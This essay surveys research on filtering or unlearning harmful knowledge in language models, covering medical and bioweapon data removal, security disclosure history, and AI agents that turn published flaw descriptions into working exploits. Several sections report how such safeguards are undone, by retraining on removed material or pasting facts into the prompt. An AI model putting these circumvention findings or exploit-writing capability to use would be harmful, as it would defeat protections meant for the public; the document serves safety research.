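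All the models in the 4chan experiment were trained on the same C4 text, including its news reports and advice pages, and those also trained on 4chan still recognised toxicity better. So the protective writing in C4 wasn't enough to teach a small model everything about toxicity that it could learn from 4chan's abuse. But C4's makers had already removed pages containing words from a blocklist, probably including many of the pages that quote abuse most directly. Protective writing might have taught the models more if the blocklist had removed less of it.

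Fraud could turn out differently. An insult is usually recognisable from its words and from the angry replies below it. The "lawyer" who rang Jay Mattier was polite, and a transcript of his call contains nothing that a toxicity filter would remove and nothing to show that he was lying. A model trained on thousands of such calls, but no warnings or news reports, might predict the caller's next words exactly with no basis for connecting them with fraud. Warnings supply that connection, so deleting them may harm the recognition of scams more than deleting counterspeech harms the recognition of insults.

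To find out, researchers could train four models on different versions of the same collection: the full version, one without scam messages, one without warnings, and one without either. They would have to replace the deleted text with unrelated text so that every model trained on the same amount, and repeat the training several times because some of the effects above are small. The test should include new scams and honest messages that resemble them, such as a bank's real fraud alert, because a model that labelled every message a scam would also catch every scam. If the model trained without warnings did about as well as the one trained on everything, filters that delete warnings by mistake would do little harm to recognition, though the model might still give worse advice. If it did much worse, developers would have a strong reason to test their filters on warnings before using them.

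## Can a whole subject be removed and still be handled safely?

Several teams have removed an entire subject from a model's training data, rather than filtering out abuse. Models trained without medical text lost most of their medical knowledge but could still tell when a text was medical. One of them learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered data. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, filtering made recognition worse. Vocabulary may explain the difference, and the vocabulary of fraud seems closer to that of toxicity than to that of medicine. Removing a subject also removes the information people need to protect themselves from its dangers, and studies of dangerous biology and weapons have hardly measured that loss.

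### Medicine out, biology in

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities. They wanted a model that was as bad as possible at medicine but still good at biology, the most closely related subject. They based their definition of medicine on the exams they planned to use as tests. It covered symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and the study of viruses, but left out public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare.

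They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. One series was trained on all the text, and another on what remained after a filter deleted medical pages. The other two series used token-level filtering. With *loss masking*, the medical words stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. With *token removal*, a blank marker replaced each medical word in the input.

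Labelling words is harder than labelling pages, since a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. The researchers identified 600 patterns in the internal activity of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, that responded to medical content. They labelled a word medical if it strongly triggered at least two of these patterns, or if it triggered one and stood next to a word already labelled medical. The second rule let the method catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate these labels using less computation.

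The document filter flagged 18 percent of pages as medical, but only about half the words on those pages were medical, and about 77 percent of all pages contained medical words. Deleting the flagged pages therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical words scattered through the rest. When the researchers varied how much each filter removed, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine.

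### A slowdown of 7,000 times

To compare the filters, the researchers asked how little computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one:

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same error on medical text

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The token-removal model would need over 7,000 hours of computing to match the medical predictions of an unfiltered model trained for one hour. The slowdown grew with model size because extra computing reduced the filtered models' medical error more slowly than the unfiltered models'.

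The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. The researchers increased the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computing grew roughly with the square of model size. The largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it used about 900 times as much computing. An unfiltered model that needed 7,000 times less computing than the largest would have been smaller than any in the comparison. Loss masking also directly affects how the model is trained to predict medical words, so Rathi and Radford consider answers to questions a fairer test.

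The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores on other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight loss in biology with token filtering. When Claude graded written answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models' correctness scores were at most a tenth of the unfiltered model's.

Many of the wrong answers were fluent. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, while the loss-masking model answered "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models took "cold" to mean a low temperature and offered cutoffs in degrees. Someone with food poisoning would be better off with a model that declined to answer. A developer also has to teach a filtered model when to decline to make it safe for its users.

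### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model can only decline medical questions if it can recognise them. Rathi and Radford tested whether linear probes fitted to each model's internal activity could separate medical words from others. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

They then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer common health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to respond normally to a mixture of everyday requests. The researchers tested the models on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times with different random starting points.

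The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

The spillover from document filtering may depend on how the model is trained to refuse. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused everyday requests. The token-removal model still refused far more health questions than the unfiltered one, so the benefit of token removal appeared in both versions of the test.

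### Unfamiliar words and familiar words in another role

Rathi and Radford argue that their results don't contradict the toxicity experiments, because the two tasks differ. If the word "botulism" never appeared in a model's training data, the model only has to detect that the word is unfamiliar. But a model trained without abuse has still encountered the word "pathetic", perhaps in a report of a football match, so to recognise an insult it has to detect that a familiar word is being used in a new way.

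The refusal results fit this explanation fairly well. Token removal kept medical words out of everything the model read, so those words should stand out most. Loss masking left them in the text, and it didn't increase refusals. Document filtering left medical words on many of the remaining pages, so unfamiliarity would have been a less reliable guide to which questions to refuse.

If the models were mostly detecting unfamiliar words, they should have trouble telling one medical topic from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with probes that had to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than the unfiltered and document-filtered models, although they could still tell either topic from non-medical text. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't give a developer fine control over several topics within the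 removed subject. They ran this test on their smallest models, which have 61 million parameters, so larger models might lose less of the ability to tell topics apart.

The explanation also has a gap, because a question made up entirely of familiar words would give a model little reason to suspect that it was about a missing subject. In the question about Covid, the filtered models took the familiar word "cold" to be about the weather.

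### Which case do fraud and manipulation resemble?

None of these experiments removed text about fraud, but a scam call uses mostly ordinary words. A model trained without that text would still have read "bail", "lawyer" and "gift card" in crime novels and on shopping sites. It might treat a request to read out gift-card numbers as a question about shopping, much as the medical models took "a cold" to be about the weather. Manipulation by a partner would be even harder to notice, because it needs no special vocabulary.

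The technical side of fraud is closer to medicine because it has its own terms, such as "SIM swapping" (taking over someone's phone number). A model that had never read these terms might notice that they were unfamiliar. Parts of software security may be similar. But most of what the victim of a family-emergency scam hears contains no such terms.

The difficulty of separating topics within a subject matters even more for fraud. Even if the filtered model could recognise that a message was about fraud, it would still have to distinguish between a scammer who wants a script and a grandmother who wants to know whether the call she just had was genuine. Refusing both would stop the scammer but leave the grandmother without help. The medical experiment avoided this problem by counting every refusal of a health question as correct, even though it used questions that ordinary people commonly search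 for.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason why filtering works better for some harms. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts that a model learns from a small share of documents, but not propensities, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. They also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity and other harmful content, and found that these weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models trained on unfiltered text.

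Fraud involves both precise facts and a tendency to deceive. Moving stolen money without leaving a trail takes specific knowledge, so filtering might make a model worse at it. But a model could learn from novels most of what it needs to lie to a frightened person. If both explanations are right, deleting everything about fraud could leave a model still able to deceive people but less able to recognise deception.

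### Dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons. They used a public test, WMDP-Bio, whose multiple-choice questions cover virology, genetic techniques and the history of bioweapons. The questions test background knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to what an attacker would need. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Most of the tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional text.

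To build the filter's blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics, and kept 6,178 of the terms. The strong version of the filter deleted every document that contained two or more of these terms. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in the last stage. The weak version used the same blocklist in the main stage, but in the last stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some.

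Random guessing would score 25 percent in the first three columns of results below. In the completion test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the list of choices. MMLU is the set of exam questions that Li and colleagues also used.

| Filter | Biothreat questions, choices shown | Biothreat questions, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
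|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Judging by the completion scores, filtering seems to have removed nearly all the knowledge this test measures. Part of the remaining score in the first column may come from skilled guessing. In the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right. The researchers had removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may have remained.

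These results came from a crude filter. On test documents that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the sensitive ones, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were sensitive. The share flagged wrongly was probably much higher in the real training text, where sensitive documents are rarer. In another version, the researchers added the classifier throughout training with a cutoff of 0.5, which kept any document rated less likely than not to be sensitive. That version removed only 0.94 percent of documents in the main stage. Based on the classifier's ratings, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist deleted were probably harmless, or roughly 31 million of the main stage's approximately 410 million documents.

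O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to reduce the filtered models' knowledge of the subject further, but this often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which improved their guesses.

### Weapons information at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on what was left. They don't say how much text the filter removed, and they describe the models' size only as "medium".

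Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions about these weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than chance and had little knowledge to lose. The researchers call the 2.9-point drop a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance. Scores for chemistry and biology, general exam questions, mathematics, programming and prose didn't drop significantly.

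The experiment is also a reason to distrust tests of filters on artificial documents. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on text written by Claude, and the most accurate was a version of Claude given written instructions for spotting weapons information. But when they used it to double-check the decisions of a classifier that takes less compute on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filtering. The researchers think that real documents differ from the artificial ones in important ways, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle for a short set of instructions.

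### Did anyone test for biosafety?

O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both checked whether filtering had damaged useful knowledge, but they based their conclusions on tests of general knowledge and ability. Those tests don't measure whether a model can still explain how to work safely with a pathogen, recognise an unusual outbreak or advise someone after a chemical leak, so a model could lose these abilities and keep its score in school chemistry.

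O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. They left out its virology questions because these overlap with the biothreat test, which makes sense for measuring the filter's side effects on unrelated biology. But virology includes much of the knowledge used to protect people from viruses, so leaving those questions out makes a loss of protective knowledge harder to see.

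The blocklist makes such a loss likely. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance" and "antimicrobial surfaces". The strong filter deleted any document with at least two listed terms, so it could easily have removed an article about monitoring a flu outbreak or developing a vaccine.

The biothreat test counts some protective knowledge as dangerous. One question in the full set is about why microbiologists and historians have trouble telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. Another is about how earlier infection with one kind of flu partly protects mice against a deadlier kind. A model that gets these wrong looks safer, although a public-health worker would want it to get them right. The researchers dropped the flu question from their main multiple-choice test, but only because other models could guess the answer.

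Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers had a similar gap. Their harmful examples answered questions about weapons, and their harmless ones answered ordinary science questions. Advice on protecting people from a nerve agent would have been a harder test, because it shares vocabulary with the weapons text. The researchers say it is an open question how precisely filtering can target harmful information when the same science has good and bad uses.

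### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still use facts that appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 summaries of sensitive biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the summary, but when given it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, writes in its plain summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the small remaining gap may mean the best answers combine the text in the prompt with what a model already knows.

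Filtering alone doesn't stop an attacker who finds the right paper from pasting it into the model's prompt, though someone who already has the paper may gain little from the model. A laboratory's safety officer could likewise supply the relevant manual for protective work. The researchers suggest that a company could connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for users it trusts.

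The test shows that the models could find an answer in a short passage, a task Claude had tried to make trivial even for non-experts. Applying a description to an unfamiliar case is harder. A model without any knowledge of fraud might read the FTC's guide and correctly report that scammers ask for gift cards, but fail to recognise a scammer who asks for a barcode payment. Someone also has to suspect fraud before giving the model the guide.

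*Circuit breaking*, further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen subject, stopped the models from using the supplied facts. It would presumably hinder the safety officer too. It also failed when the researchers first retrained the model on biology papers and then supplied the facts, a combination that defeated every defence they tried.

Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. They found that filtering matters most early in training, and that waiting until 40 percent of the way through made it about ten times less effective. A developer could therefore filter from the start and later teach the missing material to a copy of the model, rather than train a second model from scratch.

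### How long does removal last?

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also teach it the missing material. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce meaningless internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. They then trained the models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned one, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

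O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of sensitive biology papers. The models improved but still did worse on the biothreat questions than the unfiltered model did without extra training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. An attacker with enough computing power to train on the biology papers could easily train for longer. The researchers think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the collection of papers and questions they used cost over $200,000 to create.

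In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make removal last longer by also training the model against the subject. They also used medicine as their stand-in, with models of up to about a billion parameters. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the text. They then trained on the rest, and every 50 steps they added one step of *gradient ascent*, which adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions of medical text worse. For these steps they used the most medical quarter of what they had removed.

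The results below are for the largest model. The middle column shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to restore its predictions to the unfiltered model's level. Before that retraining, its error on the correct answers to exam questions was higher than the unfiltered model's, and the last two columns show the difference.

| Method | Tokens to undo it | Rise in error, medicine | Rise in error, biology |
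|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering, and DETER harmed the model's performance in biology only slightly more. This advantage grew with model size, and was only about three times in a model with 113 million parameters. But undoing DETER still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of the text used to train the model. The researchers trained each model from scratch only once, and every method they tried eventually failed.

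These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens that failed to restore the biothreat scores in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as before. The model could reach that point partly by learning the style of such papers, while still lacking many of the facts. Even after much more retraining, the DETER model did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, although by then it was no better protected than the token-filtered model.

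DETER also makes a filter's mistakes more harmful. When an ordinary filter deletes a vaccine leaflet by mistake, the model doesn't learn from it. If DETER uses the leaflet in its suppression steps, training makes the model worse at predicting the leaflet's text. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this danger for any harmless text that their classifier misjudges, but they didn't systematically vary the classifier's accuracy to measure the damage.

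## Can security knowledge be divided into attack and defence?

Computer security is harder to divide than fraud, because attackers and defenders both need to know where a system is weak. The easiest part to withhold is code that carries out an attack, and in 2025 Microsoft stopped giving such code to some of its partners. Withholding it now delays attackers less, since AI agents can often rebuild the code from a written description. Researchers have also tried to remove attack skills from trained models. Some report almost no damage to harmless skills, but their tests mostly measure general computing and include little on defence.

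### The Heartbleed advisory

On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for much of the web, released a fix for a flaw that soon became known as Heartbleed, and published an advisory of only a few sentences. Longer advisories often describe signs of intrusion and include demonstration code. This one did neither, but other people published demonstration code within about a day.

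| Part | In the case of Heartbleed | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | OpenSSL 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, and a test version of 1.0.2 | Administrators, to find the machines at risk. Attackers look for the same machines. |
| Type of flaw | A missing check let a stranger read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory | Administrators deciding how urgent the repair is, and programmers looking for similar mistakes. It also shows attackers where to start. |
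| Signs of intrusion | None in the advisory. Attacks left nothing unusual in ordinary server logs, so defenders had to look for them in network traffic. | Investigators working out whether someone has already broken in. Attackers can try to avoid leaving the signs. |
| Fix | Install version 1.0.1g, or rebuild the software without the faulty feature | Everyone who runs the software. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. |
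| Demonstration code | None in the advisory | Administrators checking that a repair worked, and makers of security products. Attackers can use it with few changes. |

No row in the table lists knowledge that is useful only to defenders. Even a fix can help attackers, because the changed lines of a program point to the mistake they correct. In 2008, Brumley and colleagues showed that software could compare the old and new versions automatically, and used it to produce attacks on five Microsoft programs from Microsoft's own security updates.

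If an editor removed everything useful to an attacker from a security advisory, only the instruction to install the update would remain. That is enough for many home users, whose computers often install updates automatically. A hospital can't update thousands of machines at once, because an update may break something else, so its staff also need to know which versions are affected and what type of flaw they have. A warning about phone fraud can leave out the steps that the target never sees, but nobody sees a server leaking its memory, so the administrator depends on someone describing it.

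Demonstration code is the most dangerous part, but it showed defenders that attackers could use Heartbleed to steal a server's private key, the secret number that proves a website is genuine. This was unclear at first, and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, doubted it. Cloudflare set up a vulnerable server and invited the public to try, and people succeeded the same day. Site owners therefore had to replace their keys as well as install the update, because a thief who already had a key could otherwise go on impersonating the site.

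### From lock-picking to full disclosure

Locksmiths argued about the same problem in the 1850s. Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith, visited London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 and picked two famous British locks, made by Chubb and Bramah. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd defended discussing the weaknesses of locks. Some people feared that this would teach dishonest readers how to be dishonest, which the book calls a fallacy because rogues already know "much more than we can teach them".

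In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, Price complained that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided they had the right tools and fingers. But he also noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. Very few people knew this, he wrote, fortunately for the nation's safes. His point weakens the argument that rogues already know everything, since a method can be published in a major reference work without many thieves noticing. It also suggests that the harm a description does depends partly on how easily people can find it. Neither man was neutral, since Hobbs went on to sell locks in London and Price made safes.

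The same argument later arose over software. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, objected in his 2001 essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* to researchers publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Several damaging worms (programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves) had just used flaws that researchers had described in this way. Culp accepted that users should hear about flaws but denied that they needed to know how an attack worked. He compared them to someone with a headache, who can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

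Bruce Schneier, a security writer, answered this kind of argument in a 2007 essay in favour of full disclosure. He recalled that when researchers reported flaws privately, companies often ignored them or threatened to sue, and told the public that the flaws were only theoretical. Companies started to repair their software reliably once researchers published the details. On this view, the details protect even people who never read them, because publication pushes the manufacturer to produce a fix, which is the aspirin in Culp's headache analogy.

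Most of the industry has since settled on a compromise in which the finder tells the manufacturer first and publishes after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days for a repair. Since 2021 it has usually waited another 30 days after a timely repair before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the update. This separates the information by time, because defenders get the fix before the explanation becomes public.

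### Do attacks rise after disclosure?

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, searched network traffic that several institutions had recorded before the advisory came out and found no attacks using the flaw. As far as anyone can tell from those recordings, attackers hadn't known about it, unlike the rogues Hobbs described. Within 22 hours of the announcement, however, people were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. That same week, someone used the flaw to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency.

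The same study also measured a benefit of warning people directly. Durumeric and colleagues emailed some operators whose machines were still vulnerable weeks later and held back from contacting others. The operators they contacted were nearly 50 percent more likely to repair their machines. Many operators, then, either hadn't heard the warning or hadn't realised it applied to them, despite the enormous publicity.

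Heartbleed may have been unusual in having no detectable attacks before disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million Windows computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone published them. Those secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After publication, attacks on some of the flaws increased by as much as 100,000 times. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because a few skilled attackers already knew about the flaws and many more joined in once they were public.

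Attackers may choose different flaws for many reasons, so comparing ways of publishing is more useful. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that the finder had announced to everyone immediately with flaws that had first gone through a more limited channel. Immediate disclosure led to earlier attacks and spread them to more targets, but it didn't change the total number of attacks. If that holds generally, limited disclosure gives defenders more time without preventing the attacks, and the extra time helps only to the extent that they use it to repair flaws.

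Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that releasing a patch (an update that repairs a flaw) can alert attackers to the flaw. Attacks spiked and then gradually declined when a manufacturer patched a flaw that wasn't yet public, but patching one that was already public reduced attacks. A later study by Arora and other colleagues supports Schneier's claim about pressure, since disclosure made manufacturers nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. These studies used data from the early 2000s, when companies were slower to repair their products and fewer criminals made a living from attacks, so the size of these effects has probably changed.

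### What Microsoft stopped sharing

Microsoft publishes most of its patches once a month. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it gives makers of security products technical details beforehand, so that they can block attacks on customers who haven't yet installed the update. The details occasionally include proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack. A maker can run the code in a laboratory to check whether its product stops the attack.

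Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft told partners about flaws in its SharePoint server software on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025. The company first saw attackers trying to exploit the flaws on 7 July. Some experts concluded from the dates that a partner had probably misused the information, and Microsoft and others blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing, which denied involvement. Nobody has publicly established that there was a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so the partners weren't the only outsiders who knew something about it.

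Microsoft changed its rules anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) dates the change to July and quotes a spokesman as saying it applies to countries where companies must report flaws to their governments. China has had such a law since 2021, and partners there would no longer receive demonstration code. Windows Central reported that they would instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patches.

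The programme's current rules allow slightly earlier access. Microsoft gives partners under mandatory-disclosure laws general information six hours before the monthly release, but no demonstration code. Partners without such obligations can get guidance 24 hours ahead, and those with a good record of sharing data and protecting customers get it five days ahead. Microsoft also invites a few others to help test the guidance. Alibaba and Baidu are still listed as partners.

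Microsoft therefore controls how much detail it shares, when it shares it and with whom. It can do this because the partners sign contracts, report back after each release and lose access if they break the rules. The restriction may leave customers of the Chinese security companies unprotected for longer, while those companies work out from a description what the attack looks like. Microsoft hasn't published evidence on how much longer that takes, or on whether the change has prevented any attacks.

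A developer filtering training data could copy only part of this. Written advisories and demonstration code look different, so a filter could keep the advisories and delete most of the code. The developer couldn't give different users different details, because everyone who uses the model gets whatever it learned. The whole approach works only if turning a description into working code takes skill and time.

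### From description to working attack

That assumption has weakened quickly. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested whether an agent based on GPT-4 could exploit 15 known flaws in real software. An agent here is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser and a command line, and act on the results. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) when given their published descriptions, but only one without them. The other models they tested exploited none, with or without the descriptions.

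This is the most direct measurement of what a published description adds, but it's a small one. The agent could browse the web, so critics suspected that it had sometimes found someone else's demonstration code. Eleven of the flaws had become public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them, so it can't simply have memorised most of the attacks. The gap between the two conditions also showed that in 2024 the model could carry out an attack once told what was wrong, but rarely found the fault by itself.

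Later systems depended less on which flaws were chosen. CVE-GENIE, which academic researchers described in 2025, uses several cooperating agents to rebuild a vulnerable program from its public record and write an attack that demonstrably works. It succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws published in 2024 and 2025, about 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The researchers gave it everything that was public, including the patches, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the description. It does show how little it now costs to produce the demonstration code that an advisory leaves out.

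In April 2026, Anthropic reported a harder test of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The company gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. The model judged 40 of them promising and wrote a working attack for more than half of those. These results are Anthropic's own, and it reported no comparison in which the model worked without the list. Anthropic also said that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unreported flaws. As models get better at finding flaws unaided, a description of a flaw should add less to their success, although it will still save them the search.

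Attackers had been getting faster before agents could do any of this. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The average is hard to interpret in more recent figures because so many attacks now come before the patch. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, reported in January 2026 that about 29 percent of the flaws it added to its list in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were published, compared with about 24 percent the year before. The list covers only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority of those published.

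The descriptions of those flaws can't have prompted the first attacks, though they may have helped later attackers. For the remaining 71 percent, defenders have to patch between the advisory and the first attack, and an agent that writes attacks for a few dollars gives them less time. Defenders can use the same agent to check whether their own machines are vulnerable, but they still have to install the patch, and an agent can't always speed that up.

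This makes it less useful for a developer to filter out demonstration code while keeping advisories. The models in these tests were presumably trained on plenty of both. A model trained without any attack code might be worse at turning a description into an attack, but it would still have learned to program from ordinary code, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Forgetting how to attack

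Several teams have tried to remove attack knowledge from models that had already learned it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an influential early example, introduced the biothreat questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, along with 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. It also introduced RMU, the method of scrambling a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. In a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2 percent, close to chance, while the overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

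That small drop hid a sharp fall in the model's score on computer security, an MMLU subject made up of ordinary course questions. Its score on college computer science held up. In biology, its virology score also fell, while its college biology score held up. Li and colleagues reported this themselves and treated it as a problem for future methods to solve.

An overall MMLU score would barely show such damage, because only 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions cover computer security. If a model's score on that subject fell from 70 percent to 25 percent, its average over all questions would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, which many researchers would report as no change.

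### Threat reports as the text to forget

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more detailed test, UNCD-Cyber, to show which parts of a model's attack knowledge survive unlearning, since a single average can hide those too. About 34,000 of its questions cover attack techniques, grouped by purpose, such as getting into a network, staying there unnoticed or taking data out. Another 2,000 or so cover computer science that the model should keep.

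Unlearning also required text to forget and text to keep. The researchers took both from threat-intelligence reports, in which security companies describe what attackers have done so that other defenders can recognise it. GPT-4o scored each report from 0 to 5 for detailed offensive content. The researchers used reports that scored 5 as the text to forget and those that scored below 2 as the text to keep, and dropped the rest.

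So the supposedly harmful half of this collection is protective writing. GPT-4o had to judge whether a text contained enough detail for someone to carry out an attack, but didn't have to consider who had written it or why. By that standard, a thorough report on how an intruder got into a hospital is worse than a vague one, although other hospitals would find the thorough one more useful. The researchers dropped the texts with middle scores, which left two clearly different collections but also removed the reports that most mix attack and defence. Unlearning would be hardest to target in those reports.

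Lang and colleagues compared eight ways of unlearning. The simplest is gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and which *DETER* also used. *Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, does the same but pushes less hard as the model forgets. If r is the probability that the model now gives a piece of text, divided by the probability it gave originally, the strength of the push is proportional to

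2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the researchers fixed at 0.1. At the start r is 1, so the strength is also 1. When the text has become a billion times less likely, the strength is about 0.22. This is meant to stop the model from falling apart. Either method can also include training on the text to keep, as in the second and third methods below. The results are for Llama-3-8B, and fluency is a score from 1 to 10 for conversation.

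| Method | Attack questions | Ordinary computer science | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 62.0% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 5.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9% | 16.0% | 28.6% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, plus text to keep | 16.8% | 30.2% | 59.8% | 3.97 |
| NPO, plus text to keep | 50.1% | 55.3% | 60.0% | 5.18 |
| RMU | 58.7% | 56.6% | 61.1% | 5.39 |

After plain gradient ascent, the model scored well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, probably because its answers followed a pattern such as favouring one letter, and its conversation got the lowest possible mark. When the training also included the text to keep, the model retained most of its general knowledge but still lost nearly half of its score in ordinary computer science. The gentler methods preserved its knowledge of computer science but also left most of the attack knowledge in place. Across all the methods and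 both models tested, scores on attack questions and on ordinary computer science rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.97.

The detailed scores also showed that forgetting was uneven. The model in the third row had a very low average but retained a good deal of knowledge about collecting data from a network after breaking in. The NPO model retained most of its knowledge about reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker studies a target. Lang and colleagues used these scores to identify what had survived, generated more text on it, and ran the unlearning again. This removed more of the chosen knowledge but slightly reduced useful ability further.

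Some of the damage came from crude methods that harm everything, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear that attack knowledge can't be separated from ordinary computing. The researchers took most of their settings from earlier work on other material and ran seven of the eight methods for only one pass through the data. Better-tuned versions might separate the two subjects more cleanly.

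### LIRA's clean result

Easley and Farquhar (2025) claim to have done that in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. Their method, LIRA, changes how a model internally represents a request, so that the later parts of the model process a question about attacking computers as if it were an ordinary one.

The unlearning version works in rounds. The researchers first train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a question belongs to the forbidden subject. They then hold the classifier fixed and adjust the model's middle layers to reduce

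a × (the probability the classifier gives to "forbidden" on forbidden questions) + b × (how far the answers to harmless questions have moved from the original model's)

where a and b set the balance between forgetting and keeping. The model now fools that classifier, so they train the classifier again and repeat. Each round removes another way of telling the two kinds of question apart.

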